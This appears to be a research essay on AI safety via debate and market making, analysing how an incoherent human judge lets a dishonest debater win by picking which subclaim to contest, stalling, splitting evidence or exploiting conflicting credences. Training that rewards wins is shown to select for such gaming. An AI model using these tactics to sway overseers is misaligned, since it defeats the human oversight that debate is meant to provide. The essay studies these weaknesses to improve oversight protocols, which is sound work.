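Let t be the cut-off for accepting a claim. If a coherent judge accepts X, then t < c(X) ≤ c(Yi) for every i, so the judge also accepts every part. The same argument applies to any part that is itself a conjunction, and so on down to the leaves. A debater therefore can't overturn a conjunction that a coherent judge accepts by attacking one of its parts.

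The result compares credences held at the same time, so Bob can still change a coherent judge's mind with evidence. If he shows the judge the billing code and c(Y2) falls to 0.2, c(X) must also fall to 0.2 or below. He would then win whether he contested Y2 or X.

The proof uses only the upper bound. Q violates this bound, so the proof's protection doesn't apply to it. P satisfies the bound and is incoherent for a different reason, so Bob gains nothing from P's conflict by choosing which part to contest.

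The protection doesn't work in reverse, because a coherent judge with a cut-off can accept every part and still reject the whole, as in the earlier examples. A judge who gives 0.51 to both Y1 and Y2 may coherently give X as little as 0.02. Alice then wins on either part while defending a claim that the judge thinks is almost certainly false. She can create such cases by splitting a claim into more parts, as with the ten services.

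Raising the threshold for accepting subclaims stops Alice from winning through the choice of subclaim, but it lets Bob do so. Suppose the judge accepts each of two subclaims only above 0.75, but still accepts X above 0.5. A coherent judge who would accept both subclaims must then accept X, because X's probability must be above 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. But a judge who gives 0.7 to Y2 and 0.6 to X now rejects Y2 while accepting X, so Bob can win by contesting Y2.

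The protection also depends on the claim being a conjunction. If a claim needs only one true subclaim, the defender picks the subclaim. The circuit game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues passes the choice between the two sides in this way. A coherent judge's credence in such a claim is at least as high as in any of its subclaims, so a coherent judge who rejects the claim rejects every subclaim, and a dishonest defender can't win by choosing among them. But a coherent judge may also accept the claim while doubting each subclaim.

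An argument that mixes the two kinds of claim can lose both protections. Suppose billing is the only other service affected. Then Y2 holds if billing already reads the new field name or has a fallback for the old one. A coherent judge could give 0.85 to Y1, 0.7 to Y2, 0.6 to X and 0.4 to each alternative. This judge accepts both X and Y2, but if Bob contests Y2 and Alice must defend one alternative, she loses with either.

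### What the honest debater stands to lose

Proponents of debate hope that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing strategy, both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Judge Q shows how debate can reward debaters for doing otherwise. Suppose judges with Q's credences hear 100 disputed deployments. The change is safe in 40 of them, only Y2 is false in 30, only Y1 is false in 20, and both are false in 10.

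| Bob's policy | Debates Bob wins | Correct verdicts on X |
|---|---|---|
| Contest only false subclaims, otherwise concede | 40 | 80 |
| Always contest Y2 | 100 | 60 |

The scrupulous Bob wins the 40 debates in which Y2 is false, concedes the 40 in which the change is safe, and loses the 20 in which only the specification is at fault. Training that rewards wins would replace him with the Bob who always contests Y2 and doesn't need to look at the code. The share of correct verdicts would then drop.

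Alice's reward also stops favouring the defence of only safe changes, because she loses to a Bob who always contests Y2 whether the change is safe or not. She does better by finding a different set of subclaims that Q believes. Irving and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. Because a debate follows one path, an honest argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the human doesn't. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues listed possible remedies, including majority votes, training for judges and finding out which questions people judge badly.

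### What the honest debater can do about it

If every debate reaches a leaf and the judge rules correctly on every leaf, the honest side wins whatever the judge thinks of X. Bob can find a false leaf if X is false and he knows where the fault is, but there is no false leaf to find if X is true. So the honest side still wins when P is wrong about the whole but right about the parts. But this requires a judge who makes no mistakes on the leaves a debater might select. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues lists good human input as a requirement separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments.

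Another objection is that the honest debater can also choose which subclaim to contest. In the digit experiment, both programs chose pixels, and the honest one won more often. But this helps only when the protocol gives the honest debater the choice. When X is true and Q is the judge, Alice needs the debate to go to Y1, but Bob chooses. If a coin flip decided who chose, she would still lose half the time. Having the choice may not be enough either, since an honest Bob loses before Judge P whichever subclaim he picks.

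After Bob contests Y2, Alice could split it into one subclaim per service and hope that Q finds each of them convincing. This may save her from losing when Y2 is true, but it may work just as well when Y2 is false, unless Q is more accurate about single services than about all of them together. Debate's designers hope that judges are more accurate on smaller questions, but coherence doesn't guarantee it.

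The honest debater can also show the judge the conflict. Alice might tell Q, "You think the change is safe. It can't be safe if it breaks another service, so you should accept Y2." Bob can answer, "You think it probably breaks another service, so you should reject X." Both inferences are valid. To remove the conflict, Q has to bring c(X) and c(Y2) to a shared value, which can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Alice wins if that value is above 0.5, and Bob wins otherwise. If Q moves both by the same amount, the shared value is 0.55 and Alice wins, whether or not the change is safe.

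Even if P repairs the incoherence, the winner may still depend on where the debate stops. For example, if P lowers the credence in each subclaim to 0.7 and raises the credence in X to 0.4, the three credences are coherent, but P still accepts both subclaims and rejects X.

A more general reply is that a bad attack should lose to a good answer if the debate goes on long enough. Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* develops this idea for judges who make mistakes. It calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a *defeater*. Suppose someone who has found $100 is advised to buy a kitten. The defeater is that they may soon move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and one could answer that a friend would take the cat. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, including bad arguments offered as defeaters. On this view, further rounds of debate correct the judge's mistakes as well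 as breaking a large question into smaller ones.

In the deployment case, Bob's attack on a true Y2 is a bad argument that temporarily convinces Q. There is a good answer to it, perhaps a test showing that billing still works. That answer might raise c(Y2) above 0.5, contrary to the earlier assumption that Q's credences had settled.

Demski also proposes a scoring rule meant to reward honesty. A debater gains 1 point for a statement that the judge thinks defeats the previous one, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no further points. Suppose Bob's attack is sure to convince Q at first, and let r be the probability that Alice gets to reply and convinces Q. Counting only these two moves, Bob expects 1 − 2r points, so he gains on average by attacking whenever r is below one half. If she replies, Alice also risks losing another 2 points if Bob answers her successfully. Demski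 notes that a debater who isn't sure of the opponent's honesty may reasonably resign early to avoid repeated losses, which could leave Bob's attack unanswered.

The essay allows that every argument, good or bad, might have a *pseudo-defeater*, an unsound reply that convinces the judge at first. Honesty is then only one of several possible equilibria. Demski later added that if a dishonest debater can keep finding convincing replies forever, the judge cannot tell the honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer its scoring rule to a zero-sum one. An incoherent judge makes pseudo-defeaters easier to find. Until Q settles the conflict, Alice can answer any doubt about Y2 by appealing to Q's belief in X, Bob can answer that by appealing to Q's doubt about Y2, and whoever speaks last may win.

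## Dutch books and debates scored by changes in the judge's credence

A judge with conflicting credences would also lose money by betting on them. If Q would bet on the deployment at odds that match its credences, a trader could place a set of bets with Q, called a *Dutch book*, that makes a profit whether or not the change is safe. Dutch books matter for debate because some designs reward debaters for changing the judge's credence, and this reward works much like a trading profit.

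### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned only in passing that someone who violates the probability axioms would be open to a Dutch book. De Finetti used the same idea to define coherence in terms of bets.

A bet can be treated as a ticket that pays 1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. A judge with credence *q* in the statement regards *q* as a fair price for the ticket, and should be willing to buy or sell it at that price. If a judge's credences violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the judge a loss (the Dutch book theorem). John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices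 guarantees a loss.

The converse follows from the table of situations used earlier. A coherent judge's credences come from such a table, and under its probabilities each ticket is worth exactly its price on average. Any combination of tickets therefore has an average gain of zero, so it can't lose money in every row.

### The books against P and Q

Judge P gives 0.8 to Y1, 0.8 to Y2 and 0.3 to X. A trader sells tickets on Y1 and Y2 to P for 0.8 each and buys a ticket on X from P for 0.3, which leaves the trader with 1.3. If both subclaims are true, the trader pays out 2 and collects 1. If only one is true, the trader pays out 1, and if neither is true, nobody pays anything.

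Judge Q assigns probability 0.7 to X and 0.4 to Y2. The trader sells Q a ticket on X for 0.7 and buys one on Y2 from Q for 0.4, which leaves the trader with 0.3. If X is true, Y2 is also true, so the payout from the Y2 ticket covers what the trader owes on X.

| Situation | Trader's profit from P | Trader's profit from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Y1 and Y2 both true | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only Y1 true | 0.3 | 0.3 |
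| Only Y2 true | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Neither true | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The guaranteed profit from each judge equals the amount by which c(X) falls outside the coherent range. P's credence in X is 0.3 below the lowest coherent value, and Q's is 0.3 above the highest. The trader can work out the bets from the judge's credences and the agreed link between X and its subclaims, without looking at the code.

### Paying a debater to move the judge

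In a debate, nobody learns whether the change was safe, so the tickets are never settled. A designer could instead score debaters by how the judge's credences move. Before each argument, the debater names a statement and a direction. If the judge's credence in the statement then rises from 0.60 to 0.75, a debater who named "up" gains 0.15 and one who named "down" loses 0.15.

A coherent judge expects to pay nothing on average under this rule. For example, suppose a judge gives 0.60 to X and is about to hear the result of a test. The judge thinks the test has a 0.7 chance of having passed, and would raise its credence in X to 0.75 on hearing that it did. Its credence after a failure must then be 0.25, because 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60. By the judge's own probabilities, naming "up" earns 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35, which is zero. In general, if *e* ranges over the things the judge might learn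 next,

Σ P(e) P(X | e) = P(X),

where P(X | e) is the probability of X given *e*. The judge's average future credence is its present credence, so the expected payment is zero at every step. The expected total is also zero, even if the debater picks each direction in light of what has happened so far.

Alice can still earn money from this judge if she knows that the test passed. She names "up", reports the result and collects 0.15. The rule is meant to pay her for telling the judge something the judge didn't know.

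The calculation requires the judge to have coherent credences at each moment and to move to P(X | e) after learning *e*. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes an agent who makes three wagers, one of them later than the others. In one outcome, the agent receives 50 cents for one wager, pays 60 cents for the later one, and gains 8 cents on the remaining wager, for a net loss of 2 cents. The agent loses the same amount in every other outcome.

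The judge must also consider why it is hearing a piece of evidence. Suppose Alice reports the test only if it passed. A judge that understands this lowers its credence to 0.25 when she is silent. If the judge ignores her silence, Alice can name "up" every time and expect to earn 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.11.

A debater can gain points from an incoherent judge without providing any evidence. Suppose a debater names "Y2 up" and "X down", then reminds Q that the change can't be safe if it breaks another service. Q resolves the conflict by giving both statements the same credence *v*. The debater scores *v* − 0.4 on Y2 and 0.7 − *v* on X, which adds up to 0.3 whatever value Q chooses.

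Against P, the debater names "Y1 down", "Y2 down" and "X up". If P raises its credence in X to 0.6, the debater scores 0.3, and any other way of making P's credences coherent gives the debater at least that much. This score equals the trader's profit from closing the Dutch book at the judge's new prices. That profit is at least 0.3 because coherent prices average over possible situations, and the trader makes at least 0.3 in each of them.

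A debater can exploit a conflict repeatedly if the judge never resolves it. Suppose Q's credence in X falls to 0.4 whenever the conversation turns to the neighbouring services and returns to 0.7 whenever it turns to the engineer's record. A debater who correctly names the direction of Q's credence before each change of subject gains 0.6 per round trip. The designer can stop this by making Alice name "X up" throughout. Her gains and losses then cancel, leaving only the difference between Q's final and initial credences in X. Alice would still want to speak last and talk about the engineer's record, so that Q's final credence is 0.7 rather than 0.4.

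### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes a training method based on predicted changes in a human's belief, using two models, M and Adv. In the simple version, M predicts the probability that the human will end up answering yes to a yes-or-no question. Adv receives this prediction and writes an argument intended to bring the human to a very different view. M then makes a new prediction given the argument, and the process repeats until M's predictions stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed. Training rewards M for accurately predicting the human's final belief and Adv for moving M's prediction far from its previous value. After training, the developers discard Adv and use M to answer questions.

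Hubinger compares Adv to a trader who can influence a market. If a ticket's price is 0.4 and the trader has an argument that will raise it to 0.7, the trader can buy the ticket, make the argument and gain 0.3. An argument that will lower the price is just as useful, because the trader can bet on "no". A stable price should therefore already reflect every argument that could move it.

Suppose the human is Judge Q, who gives X a credence of 0.7 and settles on 0.55 once someone points out the conflict with Y2. Early in training, M might predict 0.7, and Adv would earn 0.15 by pointing out the conflict. M would learn to predict 0.55 from the start, leaving Adv nothing to gain. Market making passes the betting test here, because M's predictions no longer shift predictably. But M would still predict 0.55 if the change broke the billing service and Adv had no argument that revealed the fault.

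The method fails the test if Q keeps moving. If M predicts 0.7, Adv brings up the neighbouring services, and if M predicts 0.4, Adv brings up the engineer. Even if M predicts 0.55, Adv can still move Q by 0.15 in either direction. No prediction is stable, so the answer may depend on when the process stops. Hubinger hopes that Adv will learn to expose its own earlier lies by questioning a saved copy of itself, but that wouldn't help here, because the engineer's good record and the fragile services could both be real.

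Hubinger acknowledges that there could be deceptive equilibria, in which people find false arguments more convincing than true ones. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) is more optimistic. It applies market making to groups of language models and argues that trading encourages truthful contributions because they are the most profitable. That holds only if true contributions move the price more than false ones do, which depends on whose belief the price tracks.

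Rewarding movement in either direction creates another problem. Suppose Adv has one piece of evidence that would raise the human's credence by 0.2 and another that would lower it by the same amount. Presenting them together would leave the credence unchanged, but presenting them one after the other would produce 0.4 of total movement. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar whenever their information changes the buyer's mind, and Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme was untenable because the liar would split the information into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger's answer is to make Adv *myopic*, so that it maximizes only its reward for the current step and presents all the evidence for its chosen direction at once. M also predicts the human's final belief, so once its prediction accounts for both pieces of evidence, presenting either one should not change that prediction.

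According to a comment on Hubinger's post, market making also requires more work from the human than debate does. Suppose a person who can add only two numbers at a time needs the sum of a long list. In debate, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the list's length, as in the prime-counting debate, but in market making it grows with the length itself, because the human has to reach the total from the arguments. Allowing Adv to cite M's answers to smaller questions would shorten the process, but M's errors could then support one another. For example, Adv could use M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8 to argue that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa, so the two answers would be consistent with each other but wrong.

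### A coherent judge who swings

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows that a judge's beliefs can swing wildly even when the judge is coherent. In its model, the world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of an image. Each debater sees every feature and answers with a number between 0 and 1. The debaters then take turns truthfully revealing features until the judge ends the debate. The judge starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds and updates it correctly on each feature. Each debater's payoff depends on how much closer their answer is to the judge's final belief than their opponent's answer is.

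In one example, each feature is 0 or 1, and the question is whether an odd number of the relevant features are 1. The judge thinks 1s are very rare, but every feature is actually 1. If there are ten relevant features and the judge gives each a 1% chance of being 1, the judge's credence in "odd" starts at about 0.09. After a debater reveals one feature, it jumps to 0.92, because the judge expects no more 1s. The next two reveals move it to 0.07 and then 0.93, so the judge confidently switches sides each time.

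This judge expects the next feature to be a 0 and can't foresee the swing. Under the judge's probabilities, a debater who names "up" before the first feature has an expected payment of zero. But the debaters can see the features and know what will happen, so under the named-direction rule a debater would earn more than 0.8 from each of these three moves. The zero-payment result therefore holds for a coherent judge only on average, under the judge's own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, an informed debater can profit from the error. Kovařík and Carey construct these as worst cases, but suggest that they could become normal with a biased judge.

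The debaters' payoff depends on the judge's final belief, so swings in that belief matter most to whoever speaks last. Suppose that skilled debaters would leave the judge at 0.7 if the side arguing for a higher number spoke last, and at 0.3 if the other side did. Any answer between 0.3 and 0.7 would then be optimal for the debaters, and at least one of these answers is 0.2 or more from the truth. Based on this result, Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether reversing the order of speakers greatly changes the payoffs. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

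Stalling is a separate problem in their model. A debater reveals an unlikely fault, and the opponent has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that fixes it. In the deployment debate, Bob might point out that the change disables a nightly backup, and Alice would have to show that another job has taken over. The judge's credence returns to where it started, but the debate has one fewer round left. If an objection takes one turn to make and five to answer, Bob can use up the available rounds before Alice gets to her main evidence.

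In the model, the honest answer wins if there are enough rounds for one debater to reveal every relevant feature, because either side can do so alone. If the features are independent pieces of evidence, their effects on the judge's belief add up on a suitable scale, and the order of speaking doesn't matter.

### Where debate differs from betting

People don't usually have to bet on their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent agent can avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet, and may never meet a trader clever enough to exploit the incoherence. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book would also give the agent a sure gain.

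A judge whose credences determine the rewards has less protection. The encyclopedia describes *forced betting*, in which someone must state odds and an opponent decides the size and direction of each bet. A debate that rewards changes in credence in a named direction comes close to this, because the judge can't decline and the debater chooses the direction. But the designer can limit the stakes and the number of rounds.

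A Dutch book against Q needs bets on both X and Y2, but a win-or-lose recursive debate doesn't complete the book because Q may rule only on Y2. Bob can win with that one ruling, although a single bet on Y2 at 0.4 would lose money if Y2 were false. Both kinds of exploitation come from Q's inconsistency, but a debater can win with a favourable ruling even when no profit is guaranteed.

The judge may even become more accurate when the debater makes a sure profit. Suppose Q resolves its conflict by giving 0.55 to both X and Y2. We can measure Q's error by squaring each credence's distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares. If both statements are true, the error falls from 0.45 to 0.405. If both are false, it falls from 0.65 to 0.605, and if only Y2 is true, it falls from 0.85 to 0.505. Q becomes more accurate in every case, but it now accepts Y2, so if Y2 is false,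 its verdict changes from right to wrong.

### Degrees of incoherence

A Dutch book shows that a judge is incoherent, but the trader's profit doesn't measure how incoherent, because doubling the bets doubles the profit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the guaranteed loss by a measure of the size of the bets, such as the total of the stakes or the largest stake. The rate of incoherence is the largest ratio that any set of bets can produce. For example, someone who would pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, is sure to lose 0.2. The rate is 0.1 using the total stakes of 2, and 0.2 using the largest stake of 1.

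| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bets in the book, each with a stake of 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Guaranteed loss | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Loss divided by total stakes | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Loss divided by largest stake | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The rate based on total stakes is also the amount by which each judge must change each credence in the book if it repairs them all by the same amount.

The choice of measure matters when a judge has several conflicts. If Q has the same conflict about a second, unrelated deployment, the rate based on total stakes remains 0.15, but the rate based on the largest stake doubles to 0.60. The second rate is more useful to a designer who rewards debaters for changes in credence, because a debater could gain from both conflicts.

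Neither measure shows whether a debater can change a win-or-lose verdict. A judge who gives 0.90 to Y1, 0.49 to Y2 and 0.51 to X has a rate of only 0.02 by the largest stake, but Bob wins at Y2 and loses at X. A judge who is certain of both subclaims and gives 0.55 to X has a rate of 0.45 but accepts all three statements. Researchers comparing how inconsistent two language models are may want a graded measure, but they would also need to check which side of the cut-off the credences fall on.

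### What a judge with limited time can achieve

Checking the deployment example takes a table with four rows. With Y1 and ten separate services, the table has 2,048 rows, and with 50 basic statements it has more than a million billion. Some methods can avoid writing out the table, but Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that checking coherence is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

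The proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. For each point, the judge gives a credence of 1/3 to each of the statements "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue". The judge is also certain that no point has two colours and that linked points differ in colour. If a valid colouring exists, rotating its colours produces two more, and giving each of the three colourings a probability of 1/3 matches all the judge's credences. If no valid colouring exists, no distribution matches them. A fast test for coherence would therefore be a fast test for colourability, which is known to be NP-complete.

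Each rule in this example links only two statements, and without probabilities it is easy to check whether such rules can all hold together. Checking the judge's probabilities for consistency is just as hard if some of them are conditional, as in the revised debate rules of Barnes and Christiano. But Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast method for cases where each link involves at most two statements and the links form no loops.

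The same limits apply to anyone trying to exploit the judge, since finding a Dutch book may require difficult logical reasoning. Coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has had time to prove. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using rates of incoherence as a guide for uncertainty about logical truths, which a person can learn about just by thinking or calculating.

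*Logical induction* replaces perfect coherence with a standard that a computer program can meet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, treat each mathematical sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The program's credences are the share prices, and it revises them daily. Roughly speaking, the program is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a finite amount. An efficient strategy runs in polynomial time, so its computing needs don't grow explosively.

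The full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows how to build such a program. For any trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The program combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices to meet this condition. M plays a similar role in market making when it learns predictions that Adv can't gain by moving. But the logical inductor's shares pay according to whether a sentence is true, while M's reward depends on what a human ends up believing.

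A logical inductor can be incoherent on any particular day and still meet the standard. A trader could take 0.3 from it once, as it could from P, but couldn't keep doing so forever. The guarantee applies only in the long run, but a debate lasts a few rounds and Bob needs only one favourable ruling.

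## What the debate proofs assume about consistency

Several theorems about debate give guarantees for a single debate, not just for the long run. Their proofs model the judge as a *human oracle*, a function that takes one question at a time and returns a ruling. This function can return any pattern of rulings, including Judge Q's, so the theorems can hold even for an incoherent judge. But they guarantee only that debate reaches the answer that follows from the rulings, and an incoherent judge's rulings can lead to different answers depending on which questions are asked.

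### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems. Their judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".

Without a debate, H can answer only the questions it can solve alone. If Alice may make one statement, H can also handle questions whose solutions are easy to check, because Alice can supply the solution. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

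there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this one cover every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which best play by both sides gives the right answer. The proof uses a textbook result to turn any such problem into a formula of this kind, and the check at the end of the formula serves as the judge.

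In this theorem, the designer starts with a problem and then picks a judge to suit it. For counting primes, the designer picks a judge who can add and can test whether a single number is prime. The theorem gives no guarantee about a judge the designer can't choose.

Suppose Judge Q replaces H in the deployment debate and Bob chooses the subclaim. Bob can always win by contesting Y2, so best play gives the answer "no" whether or not the change is safe, and Q's favourable view of X has no effect. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Q is not the judge that the theorem would specify for this question. Once the rules and the function are fixed, best play always has a definite result. Path dependence appears only when we compare different paths or different rules, such as rules that stop the debate at X.

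The prime-counting example avoids the difficulty because the count for a range is the sum of the counts for its two halves, so correct answers about the halves determine the answer about the whole. Credences in Y1 and Y2, however, only limit the credence in X to a range. For questions that depend on many pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They note that this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

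Irving and colleagues also observe that the theorem still holds if the judge can follow only a few consecutive statements of a long debate, because a judge can check a long computation one step at a time. Such a judge doesn't need to remember earlier rulings, and so has no occasion to notice conflicts between them. They take the theorem to suggest a threshold of judging ability, above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

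### Random rulings and the Lipschitz condition

The 2018 method of halving a dispute can fail when the disputed computation involves chance. Suppose Alice reports the result of a simulation with random events. She could choose their outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, and checking any single step would not expose her. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

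*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) offers a solution that also allows judges to disagree. In its model, a program M takes T steps to answer a question, and some steps require a human ruling. In practice, M could be a plan written in ordinary language. An oracle represents the human rulings and answers randomly, as if a different person were picked at random for each query. Each query has a fixed probability of a "yes", and the answers are independent of one another.

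The debate follows M step by step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next result is "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole part of the total. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither debater can rig it.
3. The step counts as "yes" if the resulting number is no higher than Alice's stated probability.
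4. Bob can stop the debate and object to Alice's probability. The verifier then collects many human rulings on that one step, and Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her figure.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction in the plan is to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice might leave out a study and state a probability of 3/4 that a person would find it flawed. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find it flawed. At this step, Alice has to predict what people will say about the study.

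Small errors in these probabilities can still add up. Suppose M answers "yes" only if 1,000 separate rulings are all "yes". If the probability of each "yes" slips from 1 to 0.999, the probability that M answers "yes" falls from 1 to about 0.37. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*. For the oracle O and any other oracle O′, this means that

|P(M answers yes with O) − P(M answers yes with O′)| < K × d,

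where d is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of "yes" on any single question.

An average easily meets this condition. If 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and each answer has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most 0.01. But if M computes whether an odd number of people said "yes", the same error rate gives its result a 43% chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it hardly makes sense to ask a question whose answer depends so delicately on its inputs.

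If M meets the condition, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate makes this more reliable. The number of human rulings grows with K² but not with T, so the method saves human effort when K is well below the square root of T. This describes only how the number of rulings grows, and the total can still be very large. Even with K equal to 1, the paper's constants would require about 20 million rulings on the disputed step.

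The model sets no condition on how the oracle's answers to different questions fit together. To see the effect, suppose a population of raters has Judge Q's credences as its shares, so that 90% accept Y1, 40% accept Y2 and 70% accept X. At least 30% of the raters must then be willing to accept X and reject Y2. Compare two programs:

- One asks 101 random raters about X and follows the majority. It almost always answers "yes".
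- The other asks 101 raters about Y1 and another 101 about Y2, and answers "yes" if both majorities do. It answers "no" about 98% of the time.

The theorem applies to both programs. In the theorem, the honest debater is the one who defends the answer that the program would give, so it favours Alice in a debate about the first program and Bob in a debate about the second. If the shares were coherent, a "yes" majority for X would imply "yes" majorities for Y1 and Y2, so the programs could not disagree in this direction.

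The Lipschitz condition gives some protection against slight incoherence, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it to handle estimation errors. If all of a judge's credences are within 0.01 of a coherent set, replacing the judge with the coherent one changes the probability of a "yes" by less than 0.01 × K. Judge Q is further from coherence, because resolving Q's conflict evenly means changing both c(X) and c(Y2) by 0.15. A program that asks one rater about Y1 and another about Y2, and needs both to say "yes", has a K of 2, so the bound allows a change of up to 0.30. The probability actually changes from 0.36 to about 0.50.

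This model needs some adjustment to fit a judge whose answer depends on the preceding conversation. Q might accept Y2 after hearing about the engineer's good record and reject it after hearing about the fragile neighbouring services. The model can treat these as two questions, each with its own probability, but M must then specify which one to ask, and that choice may determine the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and list flawed oracles among their open problems. They ask, for instance, whether a similar theorem could hold if the oracle were wrong on a limited set of questions.

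### Proofs of "yes" and proofs of "no"

The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines its class of problems in a way that bears more directly on consistency. Let L be the set of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The main results cover problems for which two checking programs exist, both of which run within a time limit and can consult the human oracle:

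- A question is in L exactly when some proof passes the "yes" checker.
- A question is outside L exactly when some proof passes the "no" checker.

Every question is either in L or outside it, so each must have a passing proof of "yes" or of "no", but never both.

The following derivation from this definition is not a result in the paper. Suppose the "yes" checker passes any valid argument for X whose premises the judge accepts, and the "no" checker does the same for arguments against X. The judge uses the usual cut-off of 0.5 and follows the negation rule.

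| Judge | A proof of "yes" that passes | A proof of "no" that passes |
|---|---|---|
| P | Y1 (0.8) and Y2 (0.8), so X | Not X (0.7) |
| Q | X (0.7) | Not Y2 (0.6), so not X |
| Coherent judge with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.45 | Y1 (0.7) and Y2 (0.7), so X | Not X (0.55) |

In each row, the proof of "yes" puts the question in L and the proof of "no" puts it outside L. No set can satisfy both conditions, so with these checkers the question is outside the class and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

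The last row shows that coherent credences aren't enough when the judge applies a cut-off. The definition requires rulings that could all be true together, at least among the statements that proofs may cite. Raising the cut-off can instead leave a question with no passing proof, which also puts it outside the class. For example, if the judge accepts only statements with a credence above 0.9, none of the proofs in the table passes.

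A conflict about one deployment can also spread to other questions. Judge Q accepts X, which implies Y2, but rejects Y2. This is enough to prove any unrelated claim Z. Since X implies Y2, it also implies "Y2 or Z", and because Q rejects Y2, Z must be true. The same steps prove "not Z". A designer could block such arguments by requiring every premise to be relevant to the conclusion, but would have to define relevance.

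A simpler remedy is to limit which rulings a proof may cite. If proofs may cite only rulings on Y1 and Y2, and the judge always gives opposite rulings on a statement and its negation, exactly one kind of proof passes, however the judge rules on X. The answer is "yes" with Judge P and "no" with Judge Q. The paper similarly defines the correct answer to a leaf as the oracle's answer, and derives the correct answers to larger claims from the leaves.

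This restores the definition, but the answer then depends on which leaves the designer chooses. If proofs could cite only the ruling on X, the answer would be "no" with P and "yes" with Q.

### Local and global consistency

Even if proofs are restricted to the leaves, the judge's views of the leaves may conflict. Credences have *local consistency* if they fit together within each group made up of a claim and its immediate subclaims, and *global consistency* if they fit together across the whole argument. A debate shows the judge one group at a time, so it would help to know when local consistency guarantees global consistency.

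The mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev answered this question for probability distributions with a theorem he stated in 1959 and proved in 1962, according to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021). As Atserias and Kolaitis put it in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020), distributions that agree wherever their groups overlap always extend to a single overall distribution if and only if the groups are *acyclic*, meaning roughly that they don't link up in a loop. Database researchers proved a matching result for tables of data in 1983, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's. Atserias and Kolaitis compare the failures to M. C. Escher's impossible staircases, where each part of the picture makes sense but the whole could not exist.

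The proof for a tree of claims is easy to follow. Suppose Y2 splits into Z1, "it breaks no internal service", and Z2, "it breaks no customer-facing service". One group is X, Y1 and Y2, and the other is Y2, Z1 and Z2. They share only Y2. If the judge is coherent within each group, each group has its own table of probabilities, and both tables give Y2 the same probability. To combine them, draw a situation from the first table and note whether Y2 is true in it. Then draw Z1 and Z2 from those rows of the second table where Y2 has the same value. In symbols,

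P(X, Y1, Y2, Z1, Z2) = P(X, Y1, Y2) × P(Y2, Z1, Z2) / P(Y2).

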